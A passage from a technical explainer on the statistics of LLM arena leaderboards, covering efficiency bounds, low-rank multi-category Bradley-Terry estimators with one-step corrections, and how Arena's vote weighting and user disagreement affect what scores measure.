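If the two items are equally strong, the areas to the left and right of zero cancel. An advantage of *g* shifts the curve sideways by *g*, which adds an area of *g* whatever the curve's shape. The average of $y^{*}$ therefore equals the gap in strength, so ordinary least squares can recover the strengths.

They prove that the estimates are consistent and asymptotically normal as the number of items grows, if every pair is compared a fixed number of times, but they don't derive an efficiency bound. In a simulation with about 100 items and one comparison per pair, they compared the bias of their method with that of a Bradley-Terry fit. The table gives the bias for the strongest item they list.

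| True noise | Bias of Bradley-Terry fit | Bias of Song and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.167 | −0.008 |
| Logistic, variance 1 | 0.206 | −0.016 |
| Mixture of two normals, variance 1 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Standard logistic | 0.012 | −0.070 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than it looks. In the second row, the noise is logistic, as the model assumes, and only its scale differs. The fit is wrong because the researchers also fixed the coefficient of *x* at 1 there, which imposes the wrong scale. If they had estimated that coefficient instead, the Bradley-Terry model would fit these data exactly. The wrong scale probably also explains much of the bias in the other two rows with variance 1.

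The method would be hard to use in an arena. The obvious special regressor is the difference in length between the two answers, but its distribution depends on which models are compared, and Song and colleagues estimate a single density for all pairs. The length difference would also have to be independent of everything else that affects the vote, and vary enough to make the weakest model beat the strongest.

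The third unknown is how strengths depend on the prompt. Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, let each model's strength be an almost arbitrary function $\theta_i(x)$ of the prompt *x* and assume the Bradley-Terry model only for votes on the same prompt. Their target is the average gap over a domain Ω, such as medical questions, with prompts outside the domain counted as zero:

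$$Q_{ab}(\Omega)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1[x\in\Omega]\,(\theta_a(x)-\theta_b(x))\big]$$

A neural network or another flexible method supplies the first estimate of the functions. Its bias is usually too large to ignore relative to the standard error, so the one-step correction matters here. The correction follows random paths of battles from *a* to *b*, choosing each next opponent with probability proportional to the Fisher information of the link. Averaging over all paths again gives the voltages of the circuit, with a separate circuit for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that the corrected estimator reaches the efficiency bound. Its variance has two terms: the effective resistance, averaged over the prompts in the domain, and a usually smaller term for how much the gap varies between prompts.

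This freedom depends on several conditions. The prompts must come from the same distribution for every pair, and one step in the proof requires each model to have at least 40 log *n* opponents on average, where *n* is now the number of models. For 427 models, that is 242 opponents. The mean squared error of the first estimate must also fall faster than 1/(*n*³*p*), where *p* is the share of pairs that meet. For 30 models that all meet, this is 1/27,000, which corresponds to a typical error of about one Arena point. The theorem gives rates without specifying constants, but this accuracy is clearly hard to reach for a neural network trained on sparse votes. Zhang and colleagues still rely on the Bradley-Terry model at each prompt, while *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) extends the approach to scores that don't depend on it.

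### Which estimators does the bound cover?

No positive lower bound on variance can hold for every estimator, because an estimator that always reports a gap of zero has zero variance. The usual bound applies to regular estimators. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) calls an estimator regular if a small change in the truth, about the size of the standard error, leaves the large-sample distribution of its error unchanged. Jaroslav Hájek proved in 1970 that, in large samples, the error of any regular estimator behaves like the error of an efficient one plus independent noise.

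A classic example by Joseph Hodges shows why the regularity condition is necessary. Two models have met $n$ = 10,000 times, and an analyst reports the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap between them, unless the estimated gap is smaller than $n^{-1/4}$ = 0.1 units, or 17 points, in which case the analyst reports a tie. If the models are equal, this rule is almost always exactly right and beats the bound. If the gap is really 7 points, the rule still almost always reports a tie, and its error is twice the standard error of the ordinary estimate. Regularity excludes this rule, which improves accuracy for equal models only by reducing it for models that are nearly equal.

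Theorem 3.5 of Li and colleagues covers a different class. It applies to estimators that are globally unbiased, which means that their average equals the target exactly, for every possible table of strengths. The proof follows the classical argument of Cramér and Rao. If the strengths move in a direction *h*, the average of an unbiased estimator has to move at the same rate as the target, and this rate equals the covariance between the estimator and the sum of the score functions. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For the gap between *a* and *b* on a plain board, this means

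$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\psi)\;\ge\;\frac{(h_a-h_b)^2}{n\;h^{\top}\bar L\,h}\quad\text{for every direction } h$$

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, *V*/*n*, when *h* equals the voltages *H*, the hardest direction. Unlike Hájek's theorem, this inequality holds for any number of votes.

However, no globally unbiased estimator of a gap exists. With two models and *n* votes, an estimator assigns a finite number to each possible count of wins, so its average is a polynomial in the win probability *p*. The gap is the log-odds of *p*, which isn't a polynomial on any interval. Limiting the strengths to a bounded range, as Li and colleagues do, therefore doesn't help, and neither does adding more models. Maximum likelihood, for example, is slightly biased. With 100 votes and a win probability of 60%, it overstates the gap by about 0.7 points on average, compared with a standard error of 35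 points. Read literally, the theorem therefore applies to no estimator of a gap, including the one-step estimator that Li and colleagues construct.

The formula for the bound is nevertheless correct. In the text before the theorem, Li and colleagues describe it as the limit for "any regular estimator", and their appendix derives the efficient influence function from the tangent spaces, as Hájek's theorem requires. This establishes the bound for a fixed set of models and tasks. However, their results on the one-step estimator let the table of strengths grow with the number of votes, and Hájek's theorem doesn't cover that case without further proof. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem for the plain model by using a local minimax bound. It is a lower bound on the worst average squared error over all strengths close to the true ones, and it applies even to estimators that are biased or not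 regular.

### Efficient within a wrong model

All these bounds compare estimators within a statistical model and provide no evidence that the model holds. Suppose users prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 60% of battles, and each pair has met 1,000 times. Every AI model has won half its battles, so the Bradley-Terry fit rates all three as equally strong. It estimates the gap between A and B at 0 ± 18 points, and under its assumptions no regular estimator is more precise. An analyst who used only the 1,000 battles between A and B would estimate a gap of 70 ± 22 points. By the standards of efficiency theory, this estimate uses only two thirds of the available information, but it shows that users prefer A to B, which the Bradley-Terry fit misses.

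## How can votes in one task category sharpen scores in another?

Arena's boards for single categories of prompt, such as maths or coding, have the fewest votes. If models that are strong in coding also tend to be strong in maths, coding votes could help narrow the intervals for maths scores. With a plain Bradley-Terry fit, an analyst can either pool all categories, which gives a single score and hides any differences between them, or fit each category separately, which ignores whatever they have in common.

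Li and colleagues' method, published in April 2026, lies between the two. They assume that a few shared factors generate a model's strengths in all categories. This lowers the efficiency bound by ruling out some directions in which the strengths could change. Their basic theory covers uniform sampling, where the arena draws every task and every pair of models with equal probability.

### A table of strengths

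Each model *i* can have a separate strength $T_{iu}$ in each task category *u*. If we assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds within each category, the gap between *i* and *j* on task *u* is $T_{iu}-T_{ju}$. Each category needs its own zero point, so Li and colleagues make the strengths in each category sum to zero. A model's strength is then its distance from the average model in that category. A model with 0.5 in maths and 0.2 in coding isn't necessarily better at maths, because the other models may be worse at it.

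With 200 models and 200 tasks, the table has 40,000 cells, and the zero-sum constraint leaves 39,800 free numbers. The low-rank assumption reduces them drastically. It gives each model *r* skill levels $a_{ik}$ and each task *r* weights $b_{uk}$, and sets

$$T_{iu}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}a_{ik}\,b_{uk}$$

The rank of the table is the smallest *r* for which this works. For *r* = 5, there are 1,000 weights and 995 free skill levels, since each skill has to sum to zero over the 200 models. But many combinations of skills and weights produce the same table. Doubling a skill and halving its weights changes nothing, for example. This freedom has 5 × 5 = 25 dimensions, so 1,970 free dimensions remain, or 5% of 39,800. (The theory also covers tables with more than two dimensions, such as one strength for each model, task and language.)

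Benchmark results make a low rank plausible. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a few factors capture most of the structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, and interprets the factors as quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense and resistance to misconceptions. Neither analysis uses arena votes, which also depend on style and taste, so arena data could have a different number of factors.

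The low-rank assumption constrains the scores only if there are enough models. With two models, every column of the table has the form (*g*, −*g*), so the table has rank one whatever the gaps are, and coding votes give no information about maths. In general, the rank has to be smaller than both the number of tasks and the number of models minus one.

### The bound for a low-rank table

On a plain board, the strengths can change in any direction except a shift common to all models. In a low-rank table, they can only change in ways that keep the rank at *r*, and these directions form the tangent space. With a single factor, $T_{iu}=a_i b_u$. If the skills change at the rates $\alpha_i$ and the weights at the rates $\beta_u$, the product rule gives the change in each cell:

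$$H_{iu}=\alpha_i\,b_u+a_i\,\beta_u$$

The term $\alpha_i b_u$ changes one model's strengths in all categories, in proportion to the weights. The term $a_i\beta_u$ changes all models' strengths in one category, in proportion to their skills. With at least a few models and tasks, no combination of the two terms can raise one model's strength in one category without changing other gaps in strength. With *r* factors, a direction of change is a sum of *r* expressions of the form $\alpha_i b_u + a_i\beta_u$.

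The information operator *G* describes how much information the votes give about each direction. Each task *u* has its own information-weighted Laplacian, defined as for a plain board but using only the battles on that task. *G* multiplies each column of a table by the Laplacian for its task. In the electrical analogy, each category is a separate circuit with no wires to the others. Without the low-rank assumption, a coding vote therefore has no effect on the estimated gap between two models' maths scores.

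To find the bound for the gap between models *a* and *b* on task *u*, let Γ be the table with 1 for *a* and −1 for *b* in column *u* and zeros elsewhere. Let *P* be the projection that replaces any table with the nearest one in the tangent space. The efficient influence function of a vote again has the form $(y-p)(H_{iu}-H_{ju})$, where *H* is now a table in the tangent space that solves the information equation

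$$P\,G\,H=P\,\Gamma$$

The bound for *n* votes is *V*/*n*, where $V=H_{au}-H_{bu}$. On a plain board, the same condition was $\bar L H=e_a-e_b$. The projection is new, and it connects the circuits.

### How much is a coding vote worth in maths?

Suppose four models A, B, C and D have strengths of 30, 10, −10 and −30 points in both maths and coding. The analyst assumes one factor but doesn't know that the two categories are alike. All battles are close to even, so every vote carries information of about 1/4. *G* then multiplies every zero-sum table by the same number, and *H* is a multiple of *P*Γ. With 4,800 votes spread evenly over both categories and all pairs, the standard errors in points are as follows.

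| Gap in maths | Separate fits | One shared factor | Effect of a coding vote on this pair, relative to a maths vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 12.3 | 9.1 | 82% |
| A–C | 12.3 | 10.3 | 43% |
| A–D | 12.3 | 12.0 | 5% |

For the neighbours A and B, a coding vote is nearly as useful as a maths vote. If the analyst knew that the categories were identical and pooled them, the standard error would be 8.7 points, only slightly lower than 9.1. For A and D, the strongest and weakest models, coding votes hardly help. The analyst can estimate the models' relative spacing from coding votes, but needs maths votes to estimate how much that spacing is stretched or compressed in maths. Stretching or compression changes the gap between A and D most because it is the largest.

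For nearly even battles, the general rule is that the low-rank assumption multiplies the variance of a gap by

$$1-(1-x)(1-y)$$

Here *x*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how closely the contrast between the two models lines up with the skills of all models. It is 0.1 for A and B and 0.9 for A and D. The number *y* measures how much the category dominates the factors' weights, and is 1/2 when two categories share one factor equally. The gain is large only if both numbers are small. They typically are when there are many more models and tasks than factors.

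Averaged over all pairs of models and all tasks, the variance multiplier equals the number of free parameters in the low-rank fit divided by the number in separate fits. For 200 models, 200 tasks and rank 5, it is 1,970/39,800, or 4.9%. With 60,000 votes and nearly equal models, the low-rank fit lowers the bound on a typical standard error for the gap between two models in one category from 283 points to 63. Separate fits would need about 20 times as many votes to reach the same bound.

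### The one-step estimator

To reach the bound, Li and colleagues start from a low-rank fit and correct it with votes that the fit didn't use:

1. Split the votes at random into a few folds of about equal size. Their experiments use six.
2. Set one fold aside and fit a low-rank table $\hat T$ to the votes in the other folds.
3. Solve the information equation, with estimates from the same votes in place of the unknown quantities, to find the direction $\hat H$.
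4. On the fold set aside, subtract the fitted win probability from the result of each battle, multiply the difference by $\hat H_{iu}-\hat H_{ju}$, and average. Add this average to the gap in the fitted table.
5. Repeat for every fold and average the corrected estimates.

The squared contributions of the individual votes also give the standard error.

The correction works because of the information equation. Write ⟨Γ, Δ⟩ for the sum over all cells of Γ times Δ. If the fitted table differs from the true one by a small table Δ, the fitted gap is wrong by ⟨Γ, Δ⟩. Wherever a fitted gap is too large, the favourite wins less often than the fit predicts. On new votes, the average correction is therefore about −⟨*GH*, Δ⟩, and the bias that remains is

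$$\langle \Gamma-GH,\;\Delta\rangle$$

The information equation makes Γ and *GH* agree on the tangent space, so the bias cancels for every error Δ in that space. The part of Δ outside that space comes from errors in the skills multiplied by errors in the weights, so it is much smaller when both are small.

The correction must use different votes from the fit. A fitted table adapts to the chance results in its own votes, so its residuals on those votes are too small. In the extreme case, a maximum likelihood fit on a plain board, the correction from the same votes is exactly zero. The correction uses each fold in turn, so every vote contributes to it.

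For a win probability in one category, the analyst replaces Γ with the rate at which that probability changes as each cell changes, which is Γ times *p*(1 − *p*) for a fitted probability *p*. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Why lopsided battles cause trouble

In the example with four models, every vote carried the same information, so solving the information equation took only a projection. Votes in lopsided battles carry less information, so *G* shrinks some cells of a table more than others. The result usually lies outside the tangent space, so *G* and the projection *P* don't commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them matters.

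An example with two gaps shows that the order of projecting and applying *G* matters. Suppose the low-rank structure forces both gaps to change by equal amounts, so the tangent space consists of the pairs (*t*, *t*). One gap belongs to an even match, where a vote carries information of 0.25, and the other to a 400-point mismatch, where a vote carries 0.083. Starting from (1, 0), projecting gives (0.5, 0.5), and then applying *G* gives (0.125, 0.042). Applying *G* first gives (0.25, 0), and then projecting gives (0.125, 0.125). The two results would be the same if votes in both matches carried equal information.

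For a large table, the analyst has to invert *G* within the tangent space, which means solving 1,970 equations together with 200 models, 200 tasks and rank 5. The total size of the solution stays bounded, but small errors in many cells could add up in a single cell, which matters because each vote enters the correction through only two cells. Li and colleagues measure this risk with a constant $C_A$, which describes how large any one cell of the solution can become, relative to the size of the table, if no cell on the right-hand side of the equation exceeds 1.

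Let *d* be the larger of the number of models and the number of tasks. Li and colleagues prove that $C_A$ is at most a constant times √*d*. They also prove that $C_A$ stays bounded as the table grows if all strengths are close enough to zero, because the Fisher information is then almost the same everywhere. Their proof of normality requires the number of votes to grow faster than $C_A^2\,d$, up to logarithmic factors.

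If $C_A$ is bounded, the number of votes has to grow faster than *d*, which is roughly in line with the number of free dimensions. If $C_A$ grows like √*d*, the number of votes has to grow faster than *d*², the number of cells in a square table, which would remove much of the method's benefit for sparse data. But √*d* is only an upper limit, and Li and colleagues give no example of a table for which $C_A$ grows.

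### Score whitening

Li and colleagues also propose a version of the estimator that avoids the problem. They divide each vote's residual by its Fisher information:

$$\tilde s=\frac{y-\hat p}{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$$

This is the efficient influence function for two models, and for small errors its average equals the true gap minus the fitted gap, whether the match is even or lopsided. They call the step score whitening, because it puts all votes on the same scale, as whitening does with noise in signal processing. The Fisher information drops out of the operator, and under uniform sampling what remains multiplies every zero-sum table by the same number. For *d* models and *D* tasks, the direction is then

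$$H=\frac{D(d-1)}{2}\,P\,\Gamma$$

There are no equations to solve and $C_A$ disappears, so the number of votes only has to grow faster than *d*, up to logarithmic factors. The written proof omits a factor of √*d* at one step. Restoring it would undo this gain, but a sharper inequality from the same appendix fixes the proof. The simple formula depends on uniform sampling. Under an uneven schedule, the analyst also has to divide each whitened vote by the sampling probability of its task and pair, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones.

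Whitening increases the variance. A whitened vote estimates the error in a gap with variance 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 4 for an even match and 12 for a 400-point mismatch. If the two gaps that must change by equal amounts have one vote each, one from an even match and one from a 400-point mismatch, the efficient estimator gives more weight to the more precise vote, and its variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3. The whitened estimator weights both votes equally, so its variance is (4 + 12)/4 = 4 and it needs a third more votes for the same precision. If the mismatch is 800 points, it needs nearly seven times as many. In such a match, a single upset contributes −101 to the whitened average, as much as about 50 votes on even matches.

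Whitening therefore has little downside when all matches are fairly even, but $C_A$ is likely to be harmless in that case anyway. When many matches are lopsided, $C_A$ may become a problem, but whitening then has a large downside.

### Results on simulated votes

Li and colleagues tested the method on a table of 200 models and 200 tasks with five factors. They drew all skills and weights from a standard normal distribution, then centred the table and rescaled it so that the largest strength was 5 units, or 869 points. For each simulated battle, they drew a task and a pair of models uniformly at random and decided the result by the Bradley-Terry formula.

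They fitted the table with alternating minimisation, which holds the skills fixed while it updates the weights and then does the reverse. Three rounds were enough. At 60,000 votes, they compared this fit with a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each task. The relative error below is the square root of the summed squared errors, divided by the square root of the summed squared true strengths.

| Method | Relative error | Average error in a cell | Largest error in a cell |
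|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 4.01 | 467 points | 2,137 points |
| Low-rank fit | 0.41 | 49 points | 313 points |

The low-rank fit is about ten times as accurate as the separate fits, but they are a weak baseline here. Each task has 300 votes, so a model appears in three battles per task on average, and about one in twenty models appears in none. Ford's condition will fail in practically every task, so the estimates the software returns for separate fits mean little. Ignoring the votes and reporting zero for every strength would give a relative error of 1, a quarter of the error of the separate fits.

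A fairer comparison would use separate fits that shrink each strength towards the model's score on an overall board. This wouldn't help much in this simulation, because the task weights are random numbers around zero, so a model's strengths largely cancel out across tasks. In a real arena, strong models tend to be strong in most categories, so a model's overall score is a good guess for its score in each category. The advantage of the low-rank fit over the best simple alternative is therefore probably much smaller there than the factor of ten in the simulation.

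Li and colleagues tested the intervals by repeating the experiment 500 times with new votes and counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value. They did this for one model's strength on one task and for the probability that this model beats another on the same task.

| Target | Votes | Estimator | Median standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 60,000 | efficient | 65 points | 94.2% |
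| Strength | 60,000 | whitened | 84 points | 94.0% |
| Win probability | 60,000 | efficient | 12 percentage points | 89.0% |
| Win probability | 60,000 | whitened | 15 percentage points | 91.4% |
| Win probability | 80,000 | efficient | 11 percentage points | 90.0% |
| Win probability | 80,000 | whitened | 13 percentage points | 92.8% |

With 500 repetitions, chance alone can move the coverage by about two percentage points, so the strength results are consistent with 95%. Coverage for the strength remained satisfactory in further runs with 30,000 to 100,000 votes and ranks from 2 to 10. But the intervals are wide. The efficient one is about ±128 points, far too imprecise to rank similar models in a single category, although without votes from other categories we could learn almost nothing from 300 votes per task.

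Coverage of 89% for the win probability is too low to be due to chance, and the interval misses the true value about twice as often as it should. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to higher-order errors, which arise because a win probability isn't a linear function of the strengths. The logistic curve bends noticeably over an interval of ±24 percentage points, but the formula for the standard error approximates it with a straight line. One could instead compute the interval for the gap in strength and convert its ends into win probabilities. Since a larger gap always means a higher win probability, the converted interval has exactly the same coverage as the interval for the gap.

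The whitened estimator has 63% more variance for the strength, so it would need 63% more votes to be as precise. Its coverage is no better for the strength and only modestly better for the win probability. In these simulations, $C_A$ evidently isn't large enough to justify whitening, although strengths of up to 5 units allow very lopsided battles. Li and colleagues say their experiments favour the efficient estimator because its direction can be estimated stably in these settings.

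### What a leaderboard has to satisfy

The analyst has to know the rank. If the assumed rank is too high, the estimates lose precision. With ten factors instead of five, the table of 200 models and 200 tasks has 3,890 free dimensions, so the typical standard error rises by 40%. If the assumed rank is too low, the estimates approach the wrong values, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the error.

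Suppose that model A in the four-model example is 10 points stronger in maths than the single factor implies, perhaps because its developer trained it on more maths problems. Even with unlimited votes, the one-factor fit would add only about 7 of those points to A's maths lead over B, and it would wrongly add about 3 points to A's coding lead. Both intervals would be narrow but centred on the wrong values. The simulations can't reveal this error because Li and colleagues generated the votes from a low-rank table and supplied the correct rank. For real Arena votes, they chose a rank of three.

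The theory also requires incoherence, which means that no single model or task may dominate a factor. A category for a language that only a few models handle well could violate this. If the category needs its own factor, *y* is close to 1 in the formula for the variance, and votes from other categories don't help. Leaving the factor out would avoid this problem but make the table wrong for that category. The categories that differ most from the rest therefore still need their own votes.

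The weakest factor must also not be too small compared with the strongest. The simulation is designed so that the factors are of similar size. On a real board, general ability is likely to be by far the largest factor, and the smaller ones are harder to estimate. These smaller factors determine how a model's rank in maths differs from its rank in coding, which is the reason for having separate boards.

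Strengths have to stay within fixed limits as new models join, so that the outcome of every battle remains uncertain. On a board that spans 800 points, a vote on the most lopsided match carries about 1/25 of the information of a vote on an even match. The limits in the simulation allow a ratio below 1/5,000. The constants in the theorems depend on this ratio, so the theorems guarantee little for a table of this size, even though the simulated coverage was good. An arena can help by retiring old models from battles once much stronger ones have arrived.

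The most demanding condition is that the first estimate's error in every cell must be at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. For 200 models and 60,000 votes, this square root is 0.058 units, or 10 points, while the largest error of the low-rank fit was 313 points. The constant and the logarithms would have to account for a factor of about 30. Li and colleagues assume that an estimate this accurate is available and don't prove that alternating minimisation provides one. They show that an extra step, which refits each model's skills and each task's weights separately, reduces the largest error considerably once there are enough votes.

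Finally, the votes must carry information about every direction in the tangent space. Uniform sampling ensures this in the long run, but a real schedule may not. If a new model has only had battles in maths, its votes determine only one combination of its skills, however many votes there are, so with five factors its strength in coding could still be almost anything.

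## What do the scores measure if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong?

Nearly every result so far assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, at least within each category or prompt. If it doesn't hold, no set of strengths reproduces all the win probabilities. The fit still returns a score for every AI model, and the scores still converge as votes accumulate, but the values they converge to depend on which pairs the arena showed. Two arenas with the same users and AI models can therefore publish different scores, each with narrow intervals.

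### The target moves with the schedule

Let $q_{ij}$ be the true probability that a user prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s, averaged over users and prompts. The fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so in the long run the strengths solve

$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,q_{ij}=\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)\quad\text{for every model } i$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the sampling probability of the pair and σ is the logistic function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the two sides agree term by term at the true strengths, whatever the sampling probabilities are. If the model is wrong, only the weighted sums agree, so different weights lead to different strengths.

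The solution is a best approximation in the sense that it minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*p*) over all votes, where *p* is the probability that the fit gave to the actual result. Pairs that meet often dominate this average, so the fit approximates them closely and rare pairs badly.

An analyst can change what the scores measure by weighting the votes. Inverse-probability weighting counts each vote in proportion to $1/\pi_{ij}$, so the sampling probabilities cancel and all pairs have the same influence.

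### One triangle, two answers

Suppose three models have fought 1,000 battles: 900 between A and B, 50 between B and C, and 50 between A and C. If the model holds and all three are equally strong, the plain fit and the weighted fit both approach the true gap of zero and differ only in precision. In the electrical analogy, the direct link between A and B has a conductance of 225 and the route through C has 6.25. The plain fit combines them into a standard error of 11 points. The weighted fit gives the direct votes two thirds of the weight and the route through C one third, although only 100 votes support that route. The variance is then

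$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^2\frac{4}{900}+\left(\tfrac13\right)^2\left(\frac{4}{50}+\frac{4}{50}\right)=0.0198$$

which is a standard error of 24 points. The weighted fit would need about 4.6 times as many votes to match the plain one. The loss falls almost entirely on the pair with the most votes. For the gap between A and C, the standard error only rises from 35 to 37 points.

Now suppose that users are evenly split between A and B and between B and C, but prefer A to C with log-odds of 0.6, a win rate of 65%. No three strengths can produce this pattern. The direct votes put the gap between A and B at 0, while the route through C puts it at 0.6. The plain fit gives the route through C only 2.7% of the weight and ends up at 0.016 units, or 3 points. The weighted fit gives it a third and ends up at 0.2 units, or 35 points. (These figures treat every vote as carrying information of 1/4. The exact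 solutions are 2.7 and 34 points.)

| Gap | From the pair's own votes | Target of the plain fit | Target of the weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| B–C | 0 | 51 | 35 |
| A–C | 104 | 54 | 69 |

With 100,000 votes in the same proportions, the plain fit would give A a lead of 3 ± 2 points over B, and the weighted fit would give 35 ± 5. Each interval is correct for the quantity its fit estimates, so more votes would narrow both intervals and widen the gap between them.

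Neither number matches users' view that A and B are equally good. When all pairs count equally, though, the weighted target puts the models in the same order as their average win rates against all the others. If we add an imaginary battle of each model against itself, with a win probability of one half, the right-hand side of the equation becomes the sum of $\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j)$ over all models *j*. This sum is the same increasing function of $\theta_i$ for every model, so a higher average win rate always goes with a higher strength. In the triangle, the average win rates are 57% for A, 50% for B and 43% for C, and A ranks above B only because it does better against C.

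An average over opponents depends on which opponents are included. If the arena added a second model exactly like C, A's weighted lead over B would grow from 35 to 52 points. With ten such models it would be 87 points, even though no user had changed their mind about A or B. Arena explained in August 2025 that its fit also includes battles against retired models, because these battles reduce the variance of the other scores. This improves precision without a downside if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but otherwise a current model's score depends partly on how it did against retired models.

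### How Arena weights votes and computes intervals

Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS chose the uniform target in 2024, defining the scores as the strengths that minimise the cross-entropy when all pairs are equally likely. They estimated the scores by dividing each vote's term in the log-likelihood by the probability of sampling its pair.

Arena announced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025. According to the Arena changelog, it weights battles in inverse proportion to how frequently they appear. LMArena describes the feature in its software package as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. These descriptions aren't quite equivalent to the 2024 formula, because the weighting is based on observed frequencies instead of sampling probabilities. It is also unclear whether "frequently" refers to the pair or to the individual models, which affects the target. In the triangle,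 the target is 35 points if votes are weighted by pair and 22 points if each vote is divided by the product of its two models' battle counts.

Weighting also changes how to compute a standard error. The usual formula reads the information off the curvature of the log-likelihood, but counting a vote ten times doesn't turn it into ten votes. In the triangle, the weighted log-likelihood has the same curvature as 1,000 votes spread evenly over the three pairs, which would suggest a standard error of 16 points instead of the correct 24. The remedy is the sandwich formula:

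$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx H^{+}M\,H^{+}$$

Here *H* is the curvature and *M* is the covariance matrix of the weighted contributions $w_t(y_t-p_t)$. The analyst estimates *M* from the residuals. If the model holds and all weights are equal, *H* and *M* both equal the graph Laplacian *L*, and the formula reduces to $L^{+}$.

LMSYS cites classical results by Peter Huber and Halbert White showing that, when the model is wrong, sandwich intervals are still valid in large samples for the model's best approximation. In the triangle, they would be centred on 35 points. LMSYS compared them with bootstrap intervals and chose the sandwich because its intervals were smaller in large samples, but Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025. Arena's current formula applies to M-estimators, a general class that includes weighted fits, and accounts for the weights.

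### Do the scores "remain unbiased"?

Arena says its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased under any sampling probabilities. Whether this is true depends on what the scores are meant to estimate.

The scores can estimate true Bradley-Terry strengths only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. In that case, the plain fit approaches those strengths under any schedule that connects the AI models, so weighting is unnecessary and only makes the scores less precise. If the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, there are no true strengths, and Arena's statement can only refer to the scores that the fit would approach if the site showed every pair equally often. The weighted fit approaches those scores, as Arena promises. If the share of A–B battles in the triangle fell from 90% to 10%, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, the plain fit's target for the A–B gap would rise from 3 to 72 points,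 while the weighted target would stay at 35.

Even then, every pair must have a nonzero chance of meeting in a battle. Suppose B and C meet only once in a million battles. The weighted target for the gap between them is still 35 points, although reaching it would take an enormous number of votes. If they never meet, there are no votes to weight, so the fit adds up the other two gaps and puts B 104 points ahead of C, even though users find them equally good. This can happen when one model is retired before the other is released.

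The votes on each pair must also come from the same mix of prompts and users, because weighting each pair can't correct for differences in the mix. For example, models that Arena retired before March 2026 have no votes from the battles it now creates from ordinary chats, which have longer and harder prompts. When Arena began to count these votes, it warned that scores might shift slightly.

The word "unbiased" is also too strong, since no estimator of a log-odds gap is exactly unbiased with a finite number of votes. LMSYS does give an exactly unbiased estimator of a single pair's win probability. It divides each of the pair's results by the probability of sampling that pair, counts all other battles as zero, and averages over all battles. The lack of bias helps little in practice, because the estimator is noisier than the ordinary win rate. For an evenly matched pair that gets 5% of 1,000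 battles, its standard error is 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for the ordinary win rate.

On a large board, the variance that weighting adds to the scores depends on the pairs with the fewest votes. If all pairs have equal influence and the matches are nearly even, each opponent adds variance to a model's score in proportion to one divided by the number of battles against it. Suppose a model has fought 99 opponents 400 times each and one opponent four times. Those four battles add about as much variance as the other 39,600 together. This may partly explain why Arena can list a model with more than 130,000 votes and still report an interval of ±5 points. But weighting adds almost no variance when battles are spread close to evenly across pairs, and Arena's policy is to sample publicly available models with roughly equal probability, apart from some adjustments.

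### Do Arena's users disagree with each other?

The difference between the targets matters only if real votes depart from the model, which they might do if, for example, users disagree. The Bradley-Terry model can hold within every group of users and still fail for the pooled votes. Suppose half the users rate A above B and B above C by 2 units each, while the other half find all three equally good. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C just as often, so each gap is 139 points. The model then predicts a gap of 279 points between A and C, but A actually beats C in 74% of the pooled votes, which corresponds to a gap of 183 points.

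Groups of users with different rankings can even produce a cycle. If a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, looked for such groups in 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from public Arena data, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one weighted Bradley-Terry ranking to all the votes and 388 more to subgroups by language, language family, task, or a combination. The rankings differ considerably by language, but much less by task alone. In the rankings for language families, the top five models overall were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall rank. One of them, Grok-4, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, such as Arabic and Hausa.

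Moondra and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading, but several of their findings would look the same if all users had identical preferences. They report that 72% of decisive votes are canceled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. (In their abstract, they say nearly two thirds.) The share would also be 72% if every user had a 64% chance of preferring the stronger model, because the 36% of votes for the weaker model would cancel an equal number for the stronger one. They also find that the overall ranking gives the actual winner a probability of 70% or more in only about a tenth of votes. That is normal when most matches are close, and they acknowledge that Arena pairs similar models on purpose. They describe the top 50 models as nearly indistinguishable because they calculate that the 50 points between first and fiftieth place imply a win probability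 of only 53%. The correct figure on Arena's scale is 57%; they used *e* instead of 10 as the base of the conversion.

The subgroup rankings are harder to dismiss, but they are noisy. Some rest on only 50 votes, too few to connect all 52 models through comparisons. In an example Moondra and colleagues give from Italian creative writing, one model beat a second and a third beat a fourth. No votes compared models across the two pairs, but the software still ranked all four. Fits to so few votes produce extreme scores by chance, and the researchers judged each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. The models' scores were much further apart when votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped at random, which is evidence of real differences provided the random groups were equally small.

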